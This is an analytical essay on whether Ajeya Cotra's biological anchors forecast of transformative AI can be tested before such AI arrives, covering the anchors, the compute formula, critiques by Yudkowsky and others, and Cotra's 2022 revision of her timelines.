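# Whether the biological anchors forecast of transformative AI can be checked before transformative AI arrives

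## How the biological anchors forecast works and what would count as testing it

The biological anchors framework forecasts when someone will be able to afford to train a transformative AI system. Ajeya Cotra developed it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from advanced AI, and presented it in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. The report treats computation as the main bottleneck to AI progress. It estimates how much computation a transformative system would need by comparison with what a human brain does each second, what it does while a child grows up, and what all animal brains did over the course of evolution. Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, described the specific numbers as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to circulate the graphs, but the report spread anyway. By 2022 Epoch AI, a research group that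 studies trends in AI, thought it had probably had a major influence on many AI safety researchers, few of whom had read all of its 200-odd pages.

Transformative AI (TAI) means AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Open Philanthropy chose the term to describe an effect on the world, and means a much larger change than what people usually call a "fourth industrial revolution". Other writers define TAI differently. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists four definitions, one of which requires AI to replace humans in at least half of economically useful work, and says that nobody has made clear what a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution would look like.

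Cotra defines transformative AI (TAI) by its effect on economic growth. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years. TAI would make it grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years, as she told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview for his podcast AXRP. Annual growth would rise from roughly 3% to roughly 30%. This definition leaves open whether one program or thousands of specialised ones bring the change about, which is too vague for a forecaster to estimate a cost. Cotra therefore estimates the cost of a "transformative model", a single trained model that would have this effect on growth if people ran many copies of it.

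She then estimates how much computation it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, and in what year some company or government will be able to pay for it.

### Estimating the computation

Cotra measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The notation 1e27 means 10 to the 27th power. The compute threshold is the number of FLOP needed to train TAI with 2020 algorithms. Cotra gives it as a probability distribution built from six anchors.

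All six anchors depend in some way on how fast a brain computes. Cotra's central estimate for a human brain is 1e15 FLOP per second, from a study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. It assumes that a brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, that each fires about once a second, and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. Cotra told Filan that she considers this estimate the most important number to get right. Critics who think that neurons do a good deal of computation that this count leaves out would set it higher.

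The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. Cotra counts 32 years, or about a billion seconds, which gives 1e24 FLOP. She does not expect the methods of 2020 to learn as efficiently as a child. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from that year, learned from about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost every job that involves language. She therefore raises the estimate a thousandfold, to 1e27, and then to about 1e28 because companies could already have paid for the cheapest runs.

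The largest anchor is the evolution anchor, which estimates the computation performed by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra treats the average ancestor as something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose neurons perform perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, and assumes that 1e21 of them were alive at any time. Over 1e16 seconds, that comes to 1e41 FLOP. She thinks this would very likely be enough to train transformative AI. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, used about 1e23 FLOP. That is less than one second of computation by the evolutionary count, which implies that the run should have produced the abilities of a primitive jellyfish.

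These two estimates differ by a factor of 10^13. The three neural network anchors, which get most of the weight in the forecast, fall between them. Cotra calculates these anchors differently, starting from the size of the model and estimating how much computation training it would take.

Cotra assumes that a transformative model would do about ten times as much computation as a human brain, or 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. For a language model, that data is three or four words of text, however fast the hardware processes them. The factor of ten is a judgement. A transformative model could do without some human abilities, which lowers the requirement, but human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones (Cotra compares cameras with eyes), which raises it by more. She then assumes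 the same ratio of computation to parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, as in the networks of 2020. This implies about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

The last quantity to estimate is the amount of experience the model has to learn from, which depends on what counts as one data point. Cotra gave Filan several examples. A language model predicts the next word and gets feedback immediately, so each word is a data point. A StarCraft program may play for ten minutes before it gets feedback on whether it won. A student may work on a hard mathematics problem for an hour before checking the answer. In evolution, one data point is an animal's whole life, and the feedback is whether it reproduced.

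Cotra calls this quantity the effective horizon length. It is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It is her biggest source of uncertainty, and she considers anything from one second to several years plausible.

### The formula, with numbers in it

In words, the cost of training is the work the model does per subjective second, times the number of subjective seconds in a data point, times the number of data points. In symbols:

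Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^0.8)

F is FLOP per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length, P is the number of parameters, and K is a constant fitted to existing models. The bracket gives the number of data points. The exponent of 0.8 is Cotra's central estimate, which has wide error bars and comes mainly from measurements on language models. With this exponent, a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times as many data points. Each subjective second also takes ten times as much compute, so total training compute rises about 63 times. The formula has no term for the compute needed to simulate a world for the model to practise in, an omission that *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* discusses.

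Take F as 1e16, P as 3e14 and H as 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. For K, use 1,700, the value in one of Cotra's own worked examples. Then:

- data points: 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e14, or about two for every parameter
- training cost: 1e16 × 30,000 × 6.5e14 ≈ 2e35 FLOP

Cotra's median for horizons of about this length is 3e34 FLOP, about seven times lower. She multiplies probability distributions, whereas this sketch multiplies single values, and a factor of seven is small in an estimate that spans about 22 powers of ten. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, which Cotra calls optimistic for 2020, the compute in this sketch would cost two million trillion dollars. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary of the report for lay readers, Holden Karnofsky gives a price of the same order of magnitude and says it is far more than all the wealth in the world.

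The compute required is proportional to the horizon, H. The same model would need 2e32 FLOP with a horizon of 30 seconds and 2e38 FLOP with a horizon of a year. Because this range is so wide, Cotra divides the possible horizons into short, medium and long bands, each covering three powers of ten, which gives three neural network anchors.

She starts with the long band. She argues that a model that transformed the economy would probably have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do, and that natural selection took a great many generations to produce that ability. If each generation counts as one data point, the horizon is months or years. But researchers may find ways to shorten it. Human supervisors can reward a model for steps that look promising, without waiting for the final result. A long piece of reasoning may break down into short steps that a model can learn one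 at a time, and some habits learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. Karnofsky reports that technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis, and that some thought all the important tasks would fall at the short end of the range, where training needs the least compute.

The genome anchor uses the same formula with a much smaller parameter count, P. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes of information, and evolution searched over genomes rather than finished brains. Cotra therefore sets P at 7.5e8, keeps the brain-sized F, and assumes a horizon of one to 32 years. She doubts that anyone could design such a network soon, because it would do millions of operations per parameter, while ordinary networks do between one and a hundred. She finds the anchor more useful as a guess at how much of a model's training would need a long horizon.

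| Anchor | What it rests on | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, data points of 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-level computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, data points of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
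| Long horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, data points of 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | – | 10% |

These figures come from Cotra's text. Many readers know the report through Epoch AI's summary, which gives short horizons a weight of 15% and a median of 1e32, gives long horizons a weight of 20% and a median of 1e37, and rounds the genome anchor to 1e33. With either set of weights, the middle of the combined distribution falls among the medium horizons.

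A weight is the probability that an anchor describes the least computation that would be enough for TAI. The weights are not calculated, and Cotra told Filan that assigning them was the most subjective part of the exercise and had drawn nearly all the criticism. As a check, she gave every anchor the same weight. The median date hardly changed, but the probability of TAI within five or ten years changed a good deal.

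### From a threshold to a date

A training run that nobody could afford in 2020 may be affordable by 2050. Epoch AI summarises the three input forecasts behind this change as follows. Algorithmic progress halves the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run rises steeply until 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country.

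A rough calculation for 2050 shows how the forecast works. Cotra told Filan that spending reaches its ceiling, something like a trillion dollars, at about that date. The price of computation halves twelve times in the thirty years from 2020, so a dollar buys about 4,000 times as much and a trillion dollars buys 4e32 FLOP. Better algorithms also halve the computation needed twelve times, so each FLOP is equivalent to about 4,000 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. A developer in 2050 could therefore train anything that would have taken about 2e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The medium horizon median of 3e34 is well below that limit, and the long horizon median of 1e38 is above it. Cotra lets the price and algorithm trends flatten out over time, so the limit rises more slowly in her forecast than in this calculation.

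Cotra's model repeats the comparison for every year and calculates how much of the threshold distribution lies below the line. She assumes that if none of the anchors is enough, TAI does not arrive this century. Epoch AI reports the resulting probabilities of TAI as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reaches 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounds to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

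Strictly, these are probabilities that the computation becomes affordable, which Cotra uses as a stand-in for the arrival of TAI. TAI could come sooner if a collection of specialised systems had the same effect before any single model could, or later if developers had the money but lacked suitable data or training environments. She thinks the model overestimates the probability of TAI in the next few years and underestimates it late in the century. She is also very uncertain about the median. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, treats the report's most aggressive and most conservative settings as a 90% confidence interval for the median. Opinion has since moved towards earlier dates, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that a forecast centred on the 2050s is no longer plausible.

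### What a test would have to look like

A check on the forecast is useful only if it comes before TAI arrives. It needs a prediction about a measurable quantity that can be checked by then, and at least one possible result must be less probable if the framework is right than if some rival view is right. The prediction that larger training runs will produce more capable models is measurable and can be checked early, but hardly anyone who expects TAI from machine learning would deny it, so its success gives no reason to prefer Cotra's account to theirs.

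The framework has to be tested against a specific rival. Cotra described two camps to Filan. One expected human-level AI as soon as a computer with the power of a brain became cheap, and the other thought that deep learning would never get there. If a model learns some hour-long task with much less computation than the formula implies, that counts against the framework when the rival is the first camp. The same result may favour the framework over the second camp, because it is a bigger surprise to people who doubted that deep learning could manage the task with any amount of computation.

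The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Suppose the framework implies a 60% chance that the cost of training a certain model will fall within a certain range, and a rival implies 20%. If the cost falls within the range, the ratio is 3, and by Bayes' rule a reader should multiply the odds on the framework by 3. A reader who began at 50% would move to 75%. A reader who began at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would move to odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. If the cost falls outside the range, the ratio is 40% to 80%, or one half, and the two readers would move to about 33% and 5%.

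So two reasonable people can see the same evidence and still disagree widely, and a likelihood ratio close to 1 will hardly change either one's view. For example, the chance of reaching 2030 without TAI was about 92% on Cotra's numbers, while a sceptic who rules out TAI before 2100 would have put it at 100%. If 2030 arrives without TAI, the likelihood ratio is 0.92, which lowers a 50% credence in the framework to 48%.

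Most of what anyone can measure before TAI tests only one component of the framework. This is clearest for the input forecasts. Someone who thinks comparisons between brains and computers are worthless may still agree with Cotra about the price of chips, so if she turns out to be right about chips, that person has no new reason to accept the comparisons. Errors in different components can also cancel. If the true threshold were a hundred times higher than Cotra's estimate and algorithms had improved a hundred times more than she expected, the forecast date would be right even though both estimates were wrong.

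The anchors are also partly independent of each other. Disproving the genome anchor would remove a tenth of the total weight and leave the relative weights of the other anchors about the same. Evidence about horizon lengths affects the neural network and genome anchors but not the lifetime and evolution anchors, which don't use a horizon length in their calculations.

Evidence that supports one component of the forecast may not be enough to tell whether TAI should be expected earlier or later. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports measurements from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. The computation needed still followed a power law in model size, with an exponent similar to the one for language models, and the power law's multiplier varied a lot between environments. Both findings agree with what Cotra assumed, so a reader might reasonably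 put more weight on the neural network anchors. This would make the expected date earlier if the weight came from the evolution anchor, but later if it came from the lifetime anchor.

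## The charge that the framework cannot be tested until the end

Cotra forecasts when a transformative model becomes affordable, but not what a model trained with a thousandth or a millionth of that computation could do. AI systems could therefore improve for decades without doing anything that the framework rules out. Cotra conceded this in 2022, when she asked how well a mouse would code if someone had bred it to write code. Nobody knows, so nobody can say whether a model with the computing power of a mouse's brain codes better or worse than it should.

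Cotra made one rough comparison, judging that DeepMind's StarCraft program does about as much computation as a honeybee's brain and seems about as impressive. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the debate in *Biological Anchors* (2022), had no idea what this meant, because he could not tell what the bee was supposed to be impressive at.

Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* treats the same looseness as a merit. He likes the framework because it explains how AI could be unimpressive ten years ago, impressive but limited today, and transformative within 15 years. But the framework would fit many other histories just as well.

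Alexander also wrote a parody that shows why checking the trend lines may not help. A Victorian scientist wants to know when people will travel through space. The moon travels through space, so the scientist works out when ships will be as big as the moon. In 1858 the largest ship is about 200 metres long, and ships double in length every 18 years or so. By the scientist's figure for the moon, ships must become 1,750 times as long, which takes nearly 11 doublings and gives a date of 2052. The scientist could confirm the trend in ship length every decade and learn nothing about spaceflight, because size was the wrong thing to measure. Cotra's answer, as Alexander reports it, is that computation differs from size because, with enough of it, a programmer could rerun evolution or search every possible game of Go. On this view, knowing how to build a mind reduces the computation needed, and her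 forecast already includes a term for that.

### Yudkowsky's case that the estimate is uninformative

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the forum LessWrong, went further. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue with a series of forecasters, the last of them Open Philanthropy. He predicts that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate that puts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches the human mind) 30 years away, and that it will be "exactly as informative then as it is now". If forecasters produce the same estimate whether AGI is near or far, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the estimate is no evidence of when AGI will arrive.

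He argues that the date depends on how much computation people can buy, how much they know about building minds, and how much computation they would need to build one with that knowledge. Only the first can be read off a graph. His main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 1e13 operations per second, projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and expected strong AI at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Anyone who had tested Moravec's forecast by tracking supercomputers would have grown more confident in it every year until strong AI failed to arrive on time.

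Cotra can reply that Moravec counted the compute needed to run a mind but not the compute needed to train one. Yudkowsky answers that Moravec could not have known to include training, because most AI programs of 1988 had no separate training phase, and that the next change of method will be just as hard to foresee. He also thinks the comparison with brains would support implausible forecasts. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

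Yudkowsky then invokes Platt's law, a half-serious rule that every forecast puts strong AI 30 years ahead. Cotra's median was 32 years ahead. Alexander reports that Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, checked the rule against past predictions. A line fitted to all the predictions did not match the rule well. When Barnett left out every prediction later than 2100, a choice he called arbitrary, the match improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Karnofsky, replying to Yudkowsky in December 2021, questioned whether the rule would be damning even if it held. He argued that if TAI arrives around the middle of the century or earlier, "a few decades" has been a sensible forecast for the last few decades, and Moravec's 1988 guess looks rather good.

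A better check is to run the method again later. If it always puts transformative AI 30 years away, a run in the mid-2020s should give the mid-2050s. In a 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox took a successor to Cotra's model, which Tom Davidson built in 2023, and replaced its inputs with Epoch AI's measurements and projections. The median forecast was 2030. This suggests the 2020 inputs were inaccurate, but it also counts against Yudkowsky's claim, because the forecast changed substantially when the evidence changed.

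Yudkowsky's dialogue also contains tests that don't require waiting for transformative AI. He applied Cotra's halving time for algorithmic progress to past systems. If it held, he argued, someone using only techniques from 2017 or earlier, without the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), could match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 with about twice the computation. Someone using only the methods of 2006 could play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He plainly found both implausible.

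Alexander collects the replies from LessWrong. Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm has a range in which more computation helps, and that new algorithms mostly extend the range. Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra with her report, gave figures from chess. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the computation the winner used. But 1995 software practically cannot reach the standard of 2015, however much computation it gets. Algorithmic progress therefore looks modest when measured on a task that older software could already do, but almost unlimited when measured on a new one.

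This is awkward for Cotra, because her threshold is the compute needed to train TAI, a new task, with the old algorithms of 2020. She gives a 90% probability that the compute estimated by one of her anchors would be enough. The chess and Go examples suggest that this probability is too high, or that the threshold is only a bookkeeping device and nobody could train TAI that way with any amount of compute. These examples were already available in 2021 as evidence about the framework.

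### Whether the inputs can absorb any surprise

In Yudkowsky's imagined dialogue, Open Philanthropy mentions its term for algorithmic progress, and he replies that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" let the model hit 30 years so exactly. The worry is that anyone surprised by new evidence could change an uncertain input and get the old date back.

Alexander changed several inputs at once in Cotra's published spreadsheet. He gave the lifetime anchor more weight and the genome anchor less. He cut the ceiling on spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, and economic growth from 3% to 2%. He made the price of computation halve every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5, and sped up algorithmic progress so that the computation required halves every 1.5 years. The median forecast moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

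The forecast looks robust because his changes largely offset each other. If all the trends run unchecked from 2020 to 2050, and Cotra's own halving time for algorithms is taken as 2.5 years, his faster algorithmic progress multiplies what a developer can train by about 250, while his changes to spending, growth and prices divide it by about 150. Someone who wanted to protect a date could deliberately choose offsetting changes like these.

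Alexander was also nervous that four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, although their thresholds range over 17 powers of ten. Exponential growth explains much of this clustering. Under Cotra's trends, affordable computation grows tenfold about every two and a half years from 2025 until spending reaches its ceiling, so raising a threshold a thousandfold delays the date by only about eight years. Because very different thresholds can give similar dates, even the actual date of TAI would be a poor test of any one anchor.

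A commenter made a sharper version of the complaint in 2026, in response to Alexander's retrospective. Alexander had attributed the late date mainly to one input, algorithmic progress. The commenter suggested that social pressure might have fixed the date in advance, so that if Cotra had used a correct figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else until the result sounded reasonable. The commenter did not accuse her of deceit, but found it suspicious that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her. Alexander replied that looking into it had made him believe this less. He said Cotra had only one real study of algorithmic progress to work from, so she had little freedom in choosing that figure, and most of her other inputs were about right.

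The part about freedom is hard to accept. Cotra writes, in a passage Alexander quotes, that there is "massive room for judgment" in this input. The study found a halving time of about 16 months, and she lengthened it to two to three years. At the middle of her range, that change makes a difference of about 1,400-fold by 2050.

The views of people around Cotra are evidence on the other side. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asked readers to correct his view that long timelines and low estimates of the risk had controlled Open Philanthropy's grants, and that Oxford's effective altruists had shared these beliefs. The philosopher Toby Ord replied with the results of an exercise he ran in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Eight people gave median dates for AGI, and the middle of these was 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher,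 recalled that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. If she had been bending her forecast towards her colleagues' views, her date should have been earlier. She may have been bending it towards the views of a wider public that found short timelines embarrassing, but nobody has proposed a way to measure that, and the commenter of 2026 admitted that the hypothesis is very hard to falsify.

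Publishing the numbers removes some of the problem. Cotra released her inputs, her code and a spreadsheet, so anyone can see when an input changes. Adjusting the model produces a new forecast, and the 2020 forecast can still be judged separately.

### Karnofsky's bounds

Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticism he has heard. He thinks that developers will almost certainly not reach TAI through one enormous run of trial and error. He expects narrow systems to become useful, attract money and data, and gradually take on broader work. He also doubts that computation is the only serious obstacle. In his view the framework bounds the date without pinpointing it. By the time developers can afford even the crude route, they will have had decades to find a better one, so it would be surprising if TAI had still not arrived. He puts numbers on this, along with the range of opinion he could sympathise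 with:

| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

These bounds answer the complaint that the report gets the mechanism wrong, but they make the forecast harder to test. Karnofsky gave a 50% chance that 2060 would pass without TAI. If it does, the likelihood ratio between his forecast and that of a sceptic who was certain of this outcome is one half. A reader who began with even odds between the two would still give Karnofsky's forecast a probability of one third, after waiting several decades. An early arrival would count more against his 10% estimate for 2036 than against his main claim, which is about how late TAI could plausibly be.

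However, the bound could fail earlier. It assumes that the crude route would work, and Yudkowsky thought it probably would not. He suspected that the exact design of OpenAI's GPT models, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of GPT-4. Karnofsky replied that something close to that design was a strong contender. They disagreed about what happens when models get bigger, which can be settled without TAI.

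Alexander judges in Astral Codex Ten that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation, had mostly held by 2026, and that the paradigm had not changed. This favours Karnofsky, though developers have not kept to the exact GPT design. Since 2024 they have improved models considerably by letting them compute for longer before answering. Alexander thinks this change was too small to count as a new paradigm, but a reply on LessWrong, posted three days after his article, argued that it was just the sort of shift Yudkowsky had meant. The reply estimated that GPT-5 took no more than about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the last.

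Yudkowsky says in the dialogue that even a small shift within deep learning would undo Cotra's calculation if it cut costs by more than half every two years. Alexander's figures for algorithmic progress are well above that rate. So Yudkowsky was right that her calculation would be overtaken, apparently because her model included algorithmic progress but set its rate too low.

### Kokotajlo's frame

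Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, defended the framework in a review posted beneath *Draft report on AI timelines*. He called it the best thing written on the subject and compared it to the models that climate scientists use. (Karnofsky contrasts it with climate models, because they try to include every major factor and Cotra's model does not.) Kokotajlo claims that the model assumes almost nothing. For example, someone who thinks that data is the bottleneck can move the threshold distribution far to the right and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. He wanted everyone's timelines to be variations on the model, and his own variation had a much lower threshold than Cotra's.

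If the model can accommodate any opinion about the date, no observation can count against it. Two people who expect TAI in 2030 and 2090 could both use it, and neither outcome would confirm or refute it. It would then be more like a system of accounts than a theory, and could reasonably be judged by whether it helps people find their mistakes. It has done fairly well by that standard, since Crox could trace most of a 20-year error to particular lines in the calculation.

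Kokotajlo's "almost nothing" still leaves room to test the frame's assumption that progress in AI can be expressed as a multiple of computation. Yudkowsky denied this when he said that the first AGI might not even have the properties that Cotra's parameters describe. If the most important advances had been impossible to compare with added computation, the frame would have been useless, whatever numbers went into it. Alexander, who had found the assumption very unintuitive, thinks it has held up so far.

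The biology is much easier to replace. The AI Futures Model, from the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original version of this model still had a threshold in effective compute, but set it using the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the AI evaluation organisation METR. Its developers list large weaknesses in this method too. They do not know what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does, and have been looking at alternatives such as how much AI speeds up software engineers. But new data on task lengths arrive every few months, so this version of the framework can be checked against new evidence much more often than one based on the evolution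 of nematodes.

### Whether 2050 is already wrong

By 2025 some people were judging the forecast without waiting for a test. In the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky says that his 2021 critique was clearly correct in retrospect. Alexander is much kinder to Cotra but also rejects a date in the 2050s. The LessWrong reply to Alexander concludes that Cotra's forecast was bad and Yudkowsky's was much better.

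On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called titotal objected to Yudkowsky that nobody can call the timelines bad yet, because AGI has not arrived. Barnett added an objection about definitions, which was that Cotra's forecast was about economic growth of 20% to 30% a year. He noted that most economists would not consider even 6% plausible this century. He thinks a median of about 2050 for growth of 20% to 30% is still reasonable, and his own median is about 2045.

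Much of the disagreement therefore comes from people discussing different events. Alexander discusses the arrival of AGI, and an AI that matches human experts at most work on a computer could exist for years before growth reached 20%. Cotra also defines TAI by how fast the economy would grow if people used the software everywhere it was profitable. If laws or slow adoption held actual growth down, TAI could exist without being visible in the growth statistics, and people might still disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

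Yudkowsky's claim to have done better also has problems. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* pointed out that Yudkowsky bet at even odds in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, which the commenter read as a median of late 2028. If AI that powerful arrives in the 2040s, these guesses will look worse than Cotra's. Yudkowsky replied that his answer to Cotra had been that neither of them knew, and that he said her timelines were too long only because people insist on hearing a direction.

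Neither critics nor defenders can know yet whether the forecast of 2050 is right. Those who call it refuted are mostly comparing an old forecast with newer ones, which could also be wrong. But Barnett's defence shows only that 2050 could still be right, not that Cotra's inputs still lead to that date, and she had moved to an earlier one by 2022.

The next few years will provide some evidence. Cotra's model gave TAI about an 8% chance of arriving by 2030, while a forecast with its median in that year gives it 50%. A reader who began with even odds between the two forecasts should put about 14% on Cotra's if TAI arrives by then (a likelihood ratio of 0.16) and about 65% if it does not (a ratio of 1.84). However, Crox's recalculation, which uses a descendant of Cotra's model, also has a median of 2030. An arrival in 2030 would therefore count heavily against the numbers Cotra chose in 2020 but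 might make her method look better than it does now.

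## What Cotra counted as evidence in her 2022 revision

In August 2022, two years after doing most of the work on her report, Cotra published a new forecast. In 2020 she had given TAI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, with a median of about 2050. She now gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. These were personal estimates rather than the output of a new model, though in 2020 her personal estimates had been close to the model's output. She expected the new numbers to be volatile.

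Cotra, who developed the framework, gave reasons for changing her forecast. She listed seven updates towards earlier dates, roughly in order of importance. In the table, "reasoning" means an argument she could have made in 2020, "observation" means something that happened afterwards, and "correction" means a fix to a wrong input.

| Update, in Cotra's order | Kind | What it changes in the forecast |
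|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research is enough for TAI | Reasoning | Smaller model, shorter horizon |
| The first transformative models may not need to learn new skills efficiently | Reasoning | Shorter horizon |
| Scaled-up language models get an anchor of their own | Reasoning | More weight on a horizon of about one second |
| Investment and automation speed up research | Reasoning | Faster trends in prices and algorithms |
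| Deep learning did not hit a wall | Observation | Slightly more confidence that scaling will work |
| Benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters expected | Observation | No particular input |
| Computation was already cheaper in 2020 than she had thought | Correction | Starting price, by nearly a factor of ten |

The four updates she ranked highest are all reasoning.

### Arguments she could have made in 2020

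When she wrote the report, Cotra thought of a transformative model as one that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. In 2022 she decided that automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon build AI that could do scientific research. If human developers would need ten years to work out how to train such a model, they would need only one year if they first had AI that sped up their field tenfold.

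A model that automates one field can be smaller than a model that automates all of them. Cotra also thought that AI research suited training on short tasks. Developers can gather huge amounts of coding data, including public repositories and recordings of engineers' keystrokes. Most of the reasoning behind a program is also visible in the program itself, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting that produced it.

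Two commenters objected to this step. One doubted that human labour was the bottleneck in AI research, since even small experiments use a good deal of computation and frontier work uses far more. A laboratory with unlimited automated researchers would still be limited by its chips. The other accepted that automated search would find small improvements to architectures and training methods, but saw no evidence that these would add up to a tenfold gain. If either objection holds, automating AI research is only a stage on the way to TAI, and Cotra's higher bar from 2020 applies again.

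The second update depends on the first. Cotra had set her median horizon at several subjective hours largely because she thought a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently. Training a model to do that (meta-learning) seemed to require long data points, since each one would be a full attempt to learn a new skill. By 2022 she had seen little sign that anyone could do this training without a lot of compute. But a model could speed up AI research by working on familiar kinds of problems, and efficient learning could come with its successors.

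Her third change was to give separate weight to "GPT-N", a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. The horizons in her short horizon anchor averaged about 32 subjective seconds on a logarithmic scale, but a pure language model has a horizon of about one second. With the round numbers used earlier for the formula, training a brain-sized model with a one-second horizon takes about 6.5e30 FLOP, compared with 2e32 for a 30-second horizon. Cotra expected developers to use reinforcement learning as well as training the model to predict text, but with so much less data that it would hardly affect the total compute.

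All three are arguments for a shorter horizon, and that change alone can account for the whole shift in her median from 2050 to 2040, without any new experiment or system. A commenter who put all the weight on short horizons in a personal copy of the model, and slightly changed some other inputs, got a median of 2041, about ten years earlier than before.

The fourth argument was about the input forecasts, which Cotra had drawn as simple trend lines without much thought. Progress in chips and algorithms depends on how much people invest in research, and profitable AI would attract more investment. AI might also do some of the research. Davidson's 2023 model included this feedback, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the median moved from 2053 to 2043.

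At least two of Cotra's arguments could each move her median by about ten years, and she moved it by ten in total. The effects overlap, because a change that brings transformative AI forward leaves less time for the next one to have an effect. Even so, her arguments are more than enough to explain the revision without the evidence.

### What happened between 2020 and 2022

Cotra's model gave an 80% chance that the methods of 2020, scaled up with a large but not astronomical amount of computation, would produce a transformative model, which matches the combined weight of every anchor except evolution. Deep learning could have stalled between 2020 and 2022 but did not. This raised her confidence only modestly, because she had assumed progress would continue.

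A modest update seems right. Suppose that, if scaling were going to fail, there was a 20% chance that the failure would show within two years. Two years without a failure then have a likelihood ratio of 1 to 0.8, or 1.25, which raises Cotra's probability that scaling will not fail from 80% to 83%.

The benchmark results were more surprising. In 2021, paid forecasters predicted how well the best AI systems would do on four benchmarks by the middle of 2022. They expected about 13% on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, but the best model reached 50%. They expected about 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but the best model reached 67.5%. Cotra said this should move her towards shorter timelines, but she did not know by how much.

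It is hard to see how she could have known, since the framework does not predict what weaker models can do. Cotra had not followed specific capabilities closely and would have deferred to professional forecasters on such questions, so the view that failed was one she would have taken from them. Using that failure as evidence about the compute threshold requires a separate argument that a score of 50% on MATH is more likely if the threshold is low than if it is high, and she did not offer one.

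A commenter pointed out that both records came from fairly simple and mostly familiar techniques combined with a great deal of computation. That fits the view behind the framework's general approach, that computation is the main bottleneck. Many people who reject the brain comparisons share this view. The commenter made the point for a different reason, to argue that automating the human researchers would have made little difference.

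Cotra was also surprised in the other direction, because she had expected more vigorous commercial use of language models by then, such as assistants that write emails or do simple shopping, or coding tools that people found more exciting than OpenAI's Codex. Their absence suggested either that the models were less impressive than they looked or that turning ability into economic value was harder than she had believed. A commenter offered a third explanation, that large technology companies were holding their models back for fear of a scandal.

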